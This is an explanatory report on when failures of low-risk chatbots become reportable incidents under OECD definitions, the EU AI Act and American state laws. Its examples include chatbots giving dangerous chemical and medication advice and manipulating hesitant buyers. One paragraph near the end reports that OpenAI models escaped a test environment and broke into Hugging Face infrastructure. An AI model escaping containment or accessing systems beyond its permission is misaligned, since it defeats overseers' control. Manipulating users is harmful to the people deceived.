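# What should count as a reportable incident for low-risk conversational AI

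## Incidents, thresholds and chatbots classed as low risk

AI incident reporting means telling someone outside an organisation that an AI system has caused harm or nearly caused it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had incident reporting systems for decades, and legislators began to write them for AI in the 2020s. The new rules apply mainly to systems that sort job applicants or score borrowers, and to the few companies that train the most capable models. Most everyday chatbots, such as those on shop websites or in companion apps, fall outside them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reporting duties that existed in May 2026 and concluded that these leave the vast majority of the world's AI deployments uncovered.

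The owner of a small online shop that sells cleaning products might pay a monthly fee for a chatbot, paste a line of code into the website and upload the product list and returns policy. The bot then answers customers when nobody is at the desk. It could go wrong in several ways, and the owner may never hear about any of them. It might give harmful advice by telling a customer that descaler and bleach can go into the same toilet bowl, although the two together can release chlorine gas. It might make an unauthorised commitment by promising a refund on an opened item, which the shop's policy rules out. It might leak data by showing one customer another's name, address and order. Or it might manipulate a hesitant buyer into paying for something she did not want, by inventing a shortage or playing on her worry about her child's health.

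### Who stands behind the chatbot

Four parties are involved in these conversations. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trained the general-purpose language model that generates the replies. A chatbot vendor built a product around that model, adding standing instructions and a connection to each client's documents, and sells it to many shops. The shop makes the chatbot available to the public, and the user types the question.

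The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority" as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. A deployer need not control the technology. So the vendor is the provider here and the shop is the deployer, even if the shop's owner doesn't know which model the chatbot uses.

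A company that modifies a bought system, for instance with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. A shop probably becomes a provider if it has the bot retrained and names it after itself, but probably not if it only uploads its returns policy. A customer who chats with the bot for private purposes has no duties under the Act.

Each party sees a different part of a failure. The user knows whether anyone fell ill. The shop has the complaint, if there was one, and perhaps the transcript. The vendor can notice the same wrong answer at other shops. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered among cloud companies, developers and downstream businesses.

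### Why the law treats it as low risk

The AI Act sorts systems largely by the use their provider intends for them. The European Commission's overview describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation, and puts strict obligations on high-risk uses such as CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. A third level covers systems that create a need for transparency, and chatbots are the standard example. The Act sets no rules for the rest, such as spam filters and video games. The Council of the EU calls the third level "limited risk", a common label. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tested AI assistants on questions about the Act, marked down answers that used the label without saying that it is not a legal definition. A low-risk chatbot is therefore a conversational system that the applicable law does not class as high-risk.

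An AI system's risk class depends on its "intended purpose". Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assessor determines this purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that architecture does not determine the class either, so a recruitment tool and a shop assistant built on the same language model can fall into different classes. If the shop's owner used the assistant to screen job applications, the system could become high-risk and the shop could take on a provider's obligations. If a vendor markets a system as suitable for every use, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not keep it out of the high-risk class. In health care, *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) found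 that a patient chatbot's legal class can change with the role it adopts, how directly a patient can act on its advice and whether it takes the initiative.

The low-risk classification is a judgement about a category of applications, not a measure of how dangerous a particular bot is. *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and lists customer service chatbots beside spam filters among the applications that present no particular risks. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the EU's legislators and the Commission set the levels from the top down by assessing risk in the abstract, and whatever they did not place higher fell into a residual class. A bot that sells birthday cards and a bot that sells drain cleaner therefore get the same treatment, although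 a wrong answer from the second can put someone in hospital.

For both, the main duty is disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first exchange, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission says this covers systems including customer support and e-commerce chatbots. It also warns that a chatbot that complies with Article 50 can still breach the ban on manipulation or another law.

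Disclosure does little to protect against the four failures. It does not correct the answer about bleach or retrieve a leaked address. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that people who know they are talking to a machine still trust it, rely on it and sometimes come to regard it as a friend, so disclosure may not prevent manipulation either. The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, so it does not cover the shop's bot.

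### Incident, serious incident, hazard

Whether an event is an incident does not depend on the legal class of the system. Definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are a common starting point. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) divides events by whether harm has happened.

- An **AI incident** is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.
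- A **serious AI incident** has the same structure and a higher bar: a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious damage to property, a community or the environment.
- An **AI hazard** has done no harm so far but could plausibly lead to an AI incident. It too can be a single event, a lasting circumstance or a chain of events.

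The notes to these definitions broaden them. They count psychological harm as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. They also cover misuse and other uses outside the system's intended purpose, which the AI Act's classification disregards. All four of the shop's failures can therefore be AI incidents. On a literal reading, a dispute over a €15 refund can be one too, because the definition sets no minimum loss.

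The failure behind the bleach answer can be classified differently depending on its consequences. Suppose the product list describes the descaler as safe with all household cleaners. This is a hazard even before anyone asks about it, because the OECD counts flaws in a system's design and operating context as hazards. If a customer asks, gets the wrong answer, then reads the label on the bottle and stops, that is a near miss. The OECD would still call it a hazard, though some public incident trackers would record it as an incident. If the next customer does not read the label, breathes the gas, coughs for an hour and recovers, that is an AI incident. If she has asthma and ends up in intensive care, it is a serious AI incident.

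The bot produced the same sentence each time, but the outcome depended on a label, the ventilation in a bathroom and the state of someone's lungs. The outcome is therefore a poor guide to how badly the system failed, and a rule that only counts serious harm selects failures partly by luck. The OECD's phrase "series of events" reduces this problem a little, because it lets several small incidents add up to a serious one. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide how serious is serious enough.

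### Three separate decisions

When the owner finds the bleach transcript, there are three decisions to make, and discussions of reporting often run them together.

The easiest decision is whether to record an incident, because an entry takes only a few minutes. It needs the date, the question, the answer, what the customer did next and what the shop changed, with a copy of the transcript made before it disappears from the vendor's system. Since recording takes so little time, near misses and complaints that may turn out to be groundless also belong in the log. Nobody can tell from one odd answer whether it is part of a pattern.

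Whether a shop should tell the vendor about an incident depends more on the likely cause than on the harm. If the owner uploaded last year's returns policy, the shop is responsible for both the error and the fix. If the bot made up a refund rule that appears in no document, or displayed a stranger's order, the fault is probably in the product and affects other shops too. Such a case can warrant a call to the vendor the same day, even if nobody lost money. The vendor then has to decide on the same basis whether to tell the model developer.

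Reporting an incident to an authority or the public is the most burdensome step because it takes time, may expose customers' conversations, and can damage the shop's reputation. The choice of recipient also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the possible audiences for information from such reports: enforcement agencies, agencies without enforcement powers, companies up and down the supply chain, and the public. Data protection law has its own notification rules, which apply to a chatbot's leak as they do to any other.

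An event is reportable if the organisation must, or should, tell someone outside about it. That can mean the vendor or a regulator, but they need very different things from a shop, so using one threshold for every purpose causes problems wherever it is set. A threshold high enough to suit a regulator would leave the near miss with the bleach unrecorded, while one low enough for the shop's log would send the regulator disputed refunds from across the country.

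### What a threshold can measure

A reporting threshold can be set on several scales. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm, which the OECD drew from more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments. For a chatbot, the most useful are severity, the number of people affected, recurrence, and whether the harm is actual or potential. Likelihood belongs with them, because risk depends on both the harm and how likely it is. Reversibility also matters. The shop can pay a refund it wrongly promised or refused, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger.

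Severity and numbers are the easiest criteria to write into law, but existing rules set the thresholds very far apart. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of rules. California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most powerful models, sets its thresholds at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, uses measures such as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, or a cost above €100,000. Whether a threshold is a share or a total matters greatly to a small business. A shop with 300 chatbot users a month passes 10% when the thirty-first person is affected, but will never come near 100,000.

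Estimating the likelihood of harm requires knowing how many times it could have occurred. Three wrong answers about mixing chemicals suggest a higher likelihood if forty customers asked than if four thousand did. Mengesha and colleagues call this denominator exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. They warn that a count of incidents alone mixes up how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how readily anyone reports it. A shop can count its own chatbot's conversations, but for most kinds of AI harm, no public figures on use exist.

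Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether 200 customers getting the same wrong answer counts as one incident or 200. Gomez and colleagues would group events that share a root cause within a set period and judge the severity of the group, as DORA requires of financial firms. When they tried their criteria on ten AI incidents, they needed grouping to capture psychological harm from chatbots, because no single conversation met the threshold. Their severity scale still fitted this harm badly, since distress and emotional dependence scored in the middle of several categories and at the top of none. For constant low-level harm, they suggest watching for an abnormal change in its rate, much as banks do with fraud losses. Their framework is meant for deciding when an incident needs an international response, so its cut-offs are no use to a shop, but the grouping would work at any size.

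Another choice is whether to require reports of potential harm or only of actual harm. Most AI rules require a report only after harm has occurred, but public health rules sometimes require one sooner. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, for example, a single case of smallpox triggers notification. Gomez and colleagues would allow a report before any harm when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no one party can see both the danger and its result. The bleach answer comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the invented refund does not.

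### What the report is for

The choice of scale and reporting threshold depends on the purpose of reporting. The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American study of medical errors, distinguished reporting that holds hospitals to account from reporting that helps them become safer. It found the two purposes compatible in principle but hard to achieve with one system. Accountability systems are mandatory and concentrate on serious injury and death. For errors that did little or no harm, the study recommended voluntary, confidential reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Quality* explains that analysts could use these reports to find weak points in the health care system.

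The split has a practical reason. People who expect to be punished for a report have a reason not to make one, and a shop owner who fears that a log will be used as evidence may prefer not to keep one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that some schemes address this by accepting anonymous or confidential reports, and that aviation does so by offering limited immunity from enforcement.

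The OECD's reporting scheme is mainly meant to help policymakers and organisations learn from harms elsewhere and prevent repeats. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for both voluntary and compulsory schemes. The form makes reports comparable but does not specify when a business such as a shop should file one.

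Early warning requires reports before the facts are complete and has to tolerate false alarms. The need for it depends on how bad the next case could be and how many others run the same product. An accountability system doesn't need a report about the customer who read the label in time, because nobody was harmed. A learning system could take her case anonymously, weeks later, in a batch with similar ones. For early warning, the report should reach the vendor that same evening, because a customer at another shop may not read the label.

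## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

The AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities under Article 73, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, under Article 55. The shop that sells cleaning products and its chatbot vendor belong to neither group. They have no duty to report under these articles, even though the Act's definition of a serious incident covers any AI system and would include the harm to the customer who ended up in intensive care.

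### Four kinds of harm and three deadlines

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption in how critical infrastructure is managed or operated;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
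- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

Any one of the four outcomes is enough to make an incident serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) infers from the word "any" that the outcomes are not ranked by severity and need not occur together. The harm must have happened, so the definition excludes near misses.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Final deadlines also apply, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

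| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. If someone dies, the provider has to report as soon as it suspects that the system caused the death. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can file an incomplete report and finish it later.

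After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

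A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A small company that screens job applicants with a tool it bought could therefore have to file the report.

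### How the Commission reads the definition

The scope of the duty depends heavily on words such as "serious" and "indirectly". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures around them have complained widely. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance, but the Commission missed that date and published a draft on 26 September. In the accompanying notice, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission invited comments until 7 November, particularly on overlaps with other reporting rules.

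The European Commission does not appear to have published a final version of its draft guidance on Article 73 as of early December 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed amendments to the Act in late 2025. The draft is therefore the best available indication of how the Commission understands Article 73, but it may change, and parts of it contain only placeholders.

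The Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and it does not require anyone to report an incident that is not serious. In the European Commission's draft, incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Almost any wrong answer from a chatbot would qualify, so whether it must be reported depends on its consequences.

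The Commission's test for causation is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident. An incident can cause harm indirectly, through another person's decision. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers harm. The Commission would limit this to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm that results from a user's unexpected error would not count.

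The threshold for harm to health is lower than the word "serious" might suggest. A condition that requires a hospital stay is enough, and so is a temporary impairment of a bodily function. Serious psychological disease also counts, and the Commission calls a disease serious when it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. A customer who coughs for an hour after mixing bleach and descaler would probably fall below the threshold, while one who needs an overnight hospital stay would meet it. Distress after a manipulative conversation would count only if it developed into an illness.

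The Commission's draft sets a much higher threshold for fundamental rights incidents than the text of the Act does. Point (c) is the only part of the definition without the word "serious", so read literally, it covers any breach of a law that protects fundamental rights. The draft would count only breaches that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A shop's bot that shows one customer's address to another would fall well below this threshold, although data protection law has its own notification duty for such leaks.

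The phrase "on a large scale" does not appear in Article 3(49), and the draft guidance gives no number for it. The Commission argues that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, so every part of the definition must be read as covering only serious incidents. This is a reasonable reading of a badly matched list, but a court could disagree because guidance cannot add a condition to a law.

Under the draft, damage to property is serious if it makes the property unfit for its intended purpose. The repair cost or loss of value should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, but that alone does not make the damage serious. The Commission would also consider the property's cultural value, whether the damage is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods. If the shop's bot recommends an acidic descaler for a marble worktop and the acid leaves dull patches, the repair might well cost more than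 5% of the worktop's price. But the customer can still prepare food on the worktop, so the damage probably fails the main test. A refund that the bot invented fits the definition even less well, because no property is damaged. The OECD's definition is considerably wider on this point, because it counts financial loss as harm to property.

### A pharmacy's opening-hours bot

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy buys a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, parking and holiday closures. The vendor's instructions and sales material describe only those uses. On Saturday evening a customer asks whether the pharmacy opens on Sundays, and adds that she forgot yesterday's blood pressure tablet. The chatbot runs on a general language model that will answer almost any question, and it tells her to double tonight's dose. She takes two tablets, faints on the stairs and spends two nights in hospital.

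Under the Commission's draft, this case meets every part of the definition. The bot behaved unexpectedly, and two nights in hospital are serious harm to health. The customer would not have doubled the dose without the bot's answer, so there is a causal link, even though she decided to take the tablets. Reasonably foreseeable misuse also counts, and it is easy to foresee that people will ask a pharmacy's chatbot about medicine, even if the vendor meant it only for questions about opening hours.

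If the bot were a high-risk system and the rules for such systems already applied, the pharmacy would have to tell the vendor within 24 hours of identifying the incident, and the vendor would have to report it within 15 days, or within 10 days if the customer had died.

However, Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and giving out opening hours is not a high-risk use. Foreseeable misuse can help to establish that the bot caused the harm, but it does not affect the bot's risk class. The harm test is therefore met, but neither the vendor nor the pharmacy has a duty to report under Article 73. The number of victims does not affect the risk class either, so they would still have no duty if another hundred customers were in hospital.

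The way a vendor markets a chatbot might make it high-risk, because sales material helps determine a system's intended purpose. If the vendor's brochure showed the bot advising patients on doses, the bot could count as medical device software, and some medical devices that use AI are high-risk.

Even then, Article 73 would not require anyone to report the hospital stay. For medical devices, it limits reports to infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries. Someone would have to report the double dose under that law instead. The opening-hours bot is neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system, so neither reporting duty applies to it.

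### What the Digital Omnibus did to the dates

In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules had been due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but the Council and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

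The effect on Article 73 is less obvious. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and no amendment changes its date. Under Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless it provides otherwise. Another guide for companies, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also gives that date for everything the Omnibus did not postpone. The duty to report serious incidents is therefore formally already in force.

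In practice, the reporting duty in Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to yet, because the test for whether a system is high-risk is in Article 6, in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole Act except its bans, so it includes Article 73. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also interprets the high-risk requirements as applying to older systems only after a substantial modification.

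If a company launches a CV-sorting tool in October 2026 and the tool rejects women throughout 2027, on this reading its provider has no duty to report under Article 73. The duty may never arise if the design stays the same, and the Omnibus extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. A significant redesign in January 2028 would end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One could argue that Article 73 already binds the provider because the article's own application date has passed, but only by ignoring the exemption. Neither the Commission nor a court seems to have ruled on the point.

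The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so the Omnibus postponed it explicitly.

Another amendment in the Omnibus changes what counts as a safety component, but it does not affect the pharmacy's bot. An AI system now qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its maker presents it as a convenience. This matters only for components of regulated products that need a safety assessment by an outside body, such as certain lifts, and a pharmacy's website is not one of these products. The Act therefore still requires disclosure that the bot is an AI, but does not require anyone to report what the bot does.

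### The separate duty for model developers

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their failures could affect the EU as a whole. They must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The EU's duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), so the Omnibus did not delay it.

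Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so the details for models come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, sets out the Code's reporting deadlines. Those of 2, 10 and 15 days correspond to the deadlines in Article 73, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, have a 5-day deadline. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

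In some respects, the Code suits chatbots better than Article 73 does. It counts serious mental as well as physical harm and lets companies group similar incidents in one report. It also calls for reports to include patterns that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses, although a near miss alone does not trigger a report.

Article 55 may also cover the pharmacy's case, because the duty to report does not depend on the legal class of the product built on the model. If the vendor used a model with systemic risk, the model's developer may have to report the case within 15 days, since the output led indirectly to serious harm to the customer's health. But the developer would first have to learn of the harm. It never sees the hospital record, and Article 55 does not require the pharmacy or the vendor to pass anything on.

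The AI Office has a second reporting role under the Omnibus. It is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Providers under its supervision must send their Article 73 reports to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the authority in the provider's home country.

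This changes who receives a report, but not the threshold for reporting. If a model developer sold its own assistant as a recruitment tool, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office once the high-risk rules applied. If an independent vendor built the same tool on that developer's model, the vendor would report to a national authority. The AI Office can also supervise a developer's ordinary chatbot, for example to check that the chatbot discloses that it is an AI, but the Office will receive no Article 73 reports about it.

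### Whether product safety law fills the gap

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, looks more promising for the pharmacy's customer. It requires manufacturers to notify authorities of accidents in which a consumer product caused a death or serious effects on someone's health, and it has no high-risk class. But it defines a product as an "item" that businesses supply to consumers or that consumers are likely to use. A device with a built-in chatbot is clearly an item, but a chat window on a pharmacy's website looks more like a service, which the regulation does not cover as such.

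The software behind the window is arguably an item too, since the regulation covers items that a business supplies while providing a service. The wording does not settle this, and nobody should rely on it to produce a report. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 discusses overlaps with data protection, cybersecurity, financial and medical device law, but does not mention the General Product Safety Regulation.

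### Is the narrow scope justified?

The European Commission defends a high threshold because, without one, authorities would receive many reports of events that don't need their action or attention. This concern is substantial, since each report triggers work that must be done within seven days, and some countries set up their authorities so late that the EU had to postpone the high-risk rules.

Another argument for limiting the duty to high-risk systems is practical. Their providers will have to keep technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale, so they should have the material to investigate an incident. A five-person chatbot vendor may have little more than a month of transcripts. If it had to investigate as thoroughly as the maker of a credit scoring system, it might have to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems just to file a report.

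But Article 73 applies two filters, and the Commission's argument supports only the first. The requirement of serious harm already excludes the refunds, the near misses and the hour of coughing. The requirement of a high-risk system also excludes the pharmacy customer's case, which does need the authorities' attention. The burden of investigation is a reason to ask less of a small vendor after a hospital admission, but a weaker reason to ask for nothing, since a short notice with the transcript attached would take an afternoon.

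The gap is harder to defend given the Commission's own aims for Article 73, the first of which is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. If one vendor's chatbot gave the same harmful advice about missed tablets in forty pharmacies, an authority could see the pattern after two or three reports. Under the present rules, it may not learn of the problem until a newspaper reports it. There is a similar gap in the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. Breaking the ban does not make a chatbot high-risk, so Article 73 does not require a report.

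Coverage is uncertain even for the most powerful systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A regulator can ask about an event that has made international news, but nothing similar would prompt it to ask about one pharmacy customer who faints on the stairs.

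The duty's narrow scope also makes the Act's risk classes harder to correct. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and Article 7 requires it to consider, among other things, how much harm a use has already caused, as shown for example by reports to national authorities. The duty will eventually produce such reports for recruitment tools, which are already on the list, but not for customer service chatbots. Any evidence that these chatbots belong in a higher class will therefore have to come from other sources.

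## American state laws written for chatbots

Many American states have passed laws specifically about chatbots rather than sorting AI systems into risk classes as the EU does. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by March 2026 and notes that widely reported incidents prompted many of them. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that by the middle of the year twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a relationship with their users.

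Suppose a 16-year-old boy talks to a companion app every night. He tells it that he wants to die, and a week later he is hospitalized after harming himself. What the state learns about him depends on whether its law requires a yearly count, a report on each serious incident, or a way for his parents to complain.

### A yearly count of crisis referrals

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. The operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available to users in California, must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator must report the number of these notices each year.

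From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from engaging with such thoughts. The office then publishes data from the reports.

Operators report how often their safeguards worked, at least to the extent of putting a phone number on the screen. If the app shows the boy a notice on three evenings, the total rises by three. The report omits his hospital stay and anything the chatbot wrote after the notice. If the app never recognises what he is telling it, the total doesn't rise, so the worst failure leaves the operator with a lower number.

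Two apps could each have 1,000 conversations a year in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts. The first detects 900 of them but also shows its notice 600 times by mistake, for instance to pupils asking about *Romeo and Juliet*, so it reports 1,500 referrals. The second detects 200, shows no notices by mistake and reports 200 referrals. On the state's website, the first app looks more than seven times as dangerous, although the second left 800 of these conversations without a referral.

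An app can also have a high number because it has many users or attracts people who are already in distress. Readers would need a measure of exposure, such as the number of users or conversations, to tell these explanations apart. SB 243 excludes such a measure because the report may include only the items the law lists. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. As a result, two operators' figures may not be comparable.

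The count will still have some use. If an operator's number halves in a year while its protocol and user base stay the same, someone should ask why. A zero from an app with millions of users would suggest that its detector doesn't work. For individual cases, SB 243 relies on lawsuits, in which anyone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation. But the boy's parents will sue only if they already suspect the app.

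### Colorado and Georgia

Colorado's law applies to more chatbots. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it in April, defines a "conversational artificial intelligence service" as a publicly accessible AI system that primarily simulates human conversation. The definition does not require the system to meet users' social needs, so a general assistant that people use for homework and recipes would qualify. The governor signed the bill on 29 May 2026, and operators' duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026).

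From July 2027, operators must report every year to Colorado's Department of Law, which publishes the information. The April version of the bill requires the same count of referrals and descriptions of protocols as California. It also lets the attorney general demand any other metrics needed to judge the "efficacy and reliability" of the safeguards. The Attorney General's Office confirms that the final law includes this power.

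Colorado could use that power to correct the main weakness of the count. For example, the attorney general could have every operator run the same test conversations and report how many crisis messages its chatbot missed. That would measure failures directly, without waiting for someone to be harmed. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a 26 October hearing on draft rules. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the attorney general chose to write rules for the chatbot law without being required to, and that the draft covers the content of the yearly report.

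Georgia's governor signed a narrower law in May 2026 (Georgia Senate, *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540*, 2026). Starting on 1 July 2027, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their yearly number of crisis referrals on their websites and in their apps. It doesn't require them to send anything to the state.

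The Georgia law also defines "severe harm" as significant injury due to suicide, attempted suicide or self-harm, or significant physical injury due to threats of violence. An operator's safety protocol must detect and address severe harm, but nobody has to report it when it occurs. The definition also leaves out accidents. If a companion chatbot told a user that bleach and descaler were safe to mix and he ended up in intensive care, his injury would not count as severe harm.

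### A report within 15 days

A bill in Virginia would have required reports on individual cases. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) built this duty on three definitions:

- A "covered entity" is the operator of a chatbot with at least 500,000 monthly active users worldwide, counting all the chatbots of the company and its affiliates. Operators of chatbots that are closed to the general public, or that a business uses solely for customer service, are exempt.
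- A "covered harm" is a user's death, a suicide attempt, self-harm that requires medical attention, a psychiatric emergency that results in urgent treatment, or a serious physical injury that requires medical attention.
- A "covered incident" is any case of covered harm "arising from" a user's conversations with a chatbot.

After learning of a covered incident, the company would have had 15 days to report it to the attorney general. The report would have described the incident, the company's reasons for linking it to the chatbot, and its response. The company could then have sent corrections within 60 days. If it learned that a user was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would also have had to try to alert emergency services or the police within 24 hours.

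Under Virginia's bill, the boy's hospital stay would be a covered incident if the conversations contributed to it. The same injury to a forty-year-old man would also count, because the definitions cover users of any age, although the bill's title mentions only minors. The bleach accident would count if the chatbot had enough users and was not a shop's customer service bot. The severity threshold for harm to health is close to the EU's, but the bill applies to companies based on their number of users, while the EU's rules apply to systems based on their risk class. The bill would not have covered near misses, leaked conversations or lost money.

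The duty to report would have depended heavily on what the company happened to know. The bill required large operators to watch for suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence, but not to find out what happened to users who stopped logging in, so they would probably have learned of most cases from a parent, a lawyer or a journalist. The bill did not define "arising from", so one company might have reported every suicide it heard of among its users, while another waited for evidence that the chatbot had played a part. Waiting would have been risky, though, because each day would have counted as a new violation, with a penalty of up to $50,000.

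The reports would have been confidential, and the attorney general could have published only statistics. A company has less to fear from a confidential report, but parents could not have looked up an app's record before choosing it for their child.

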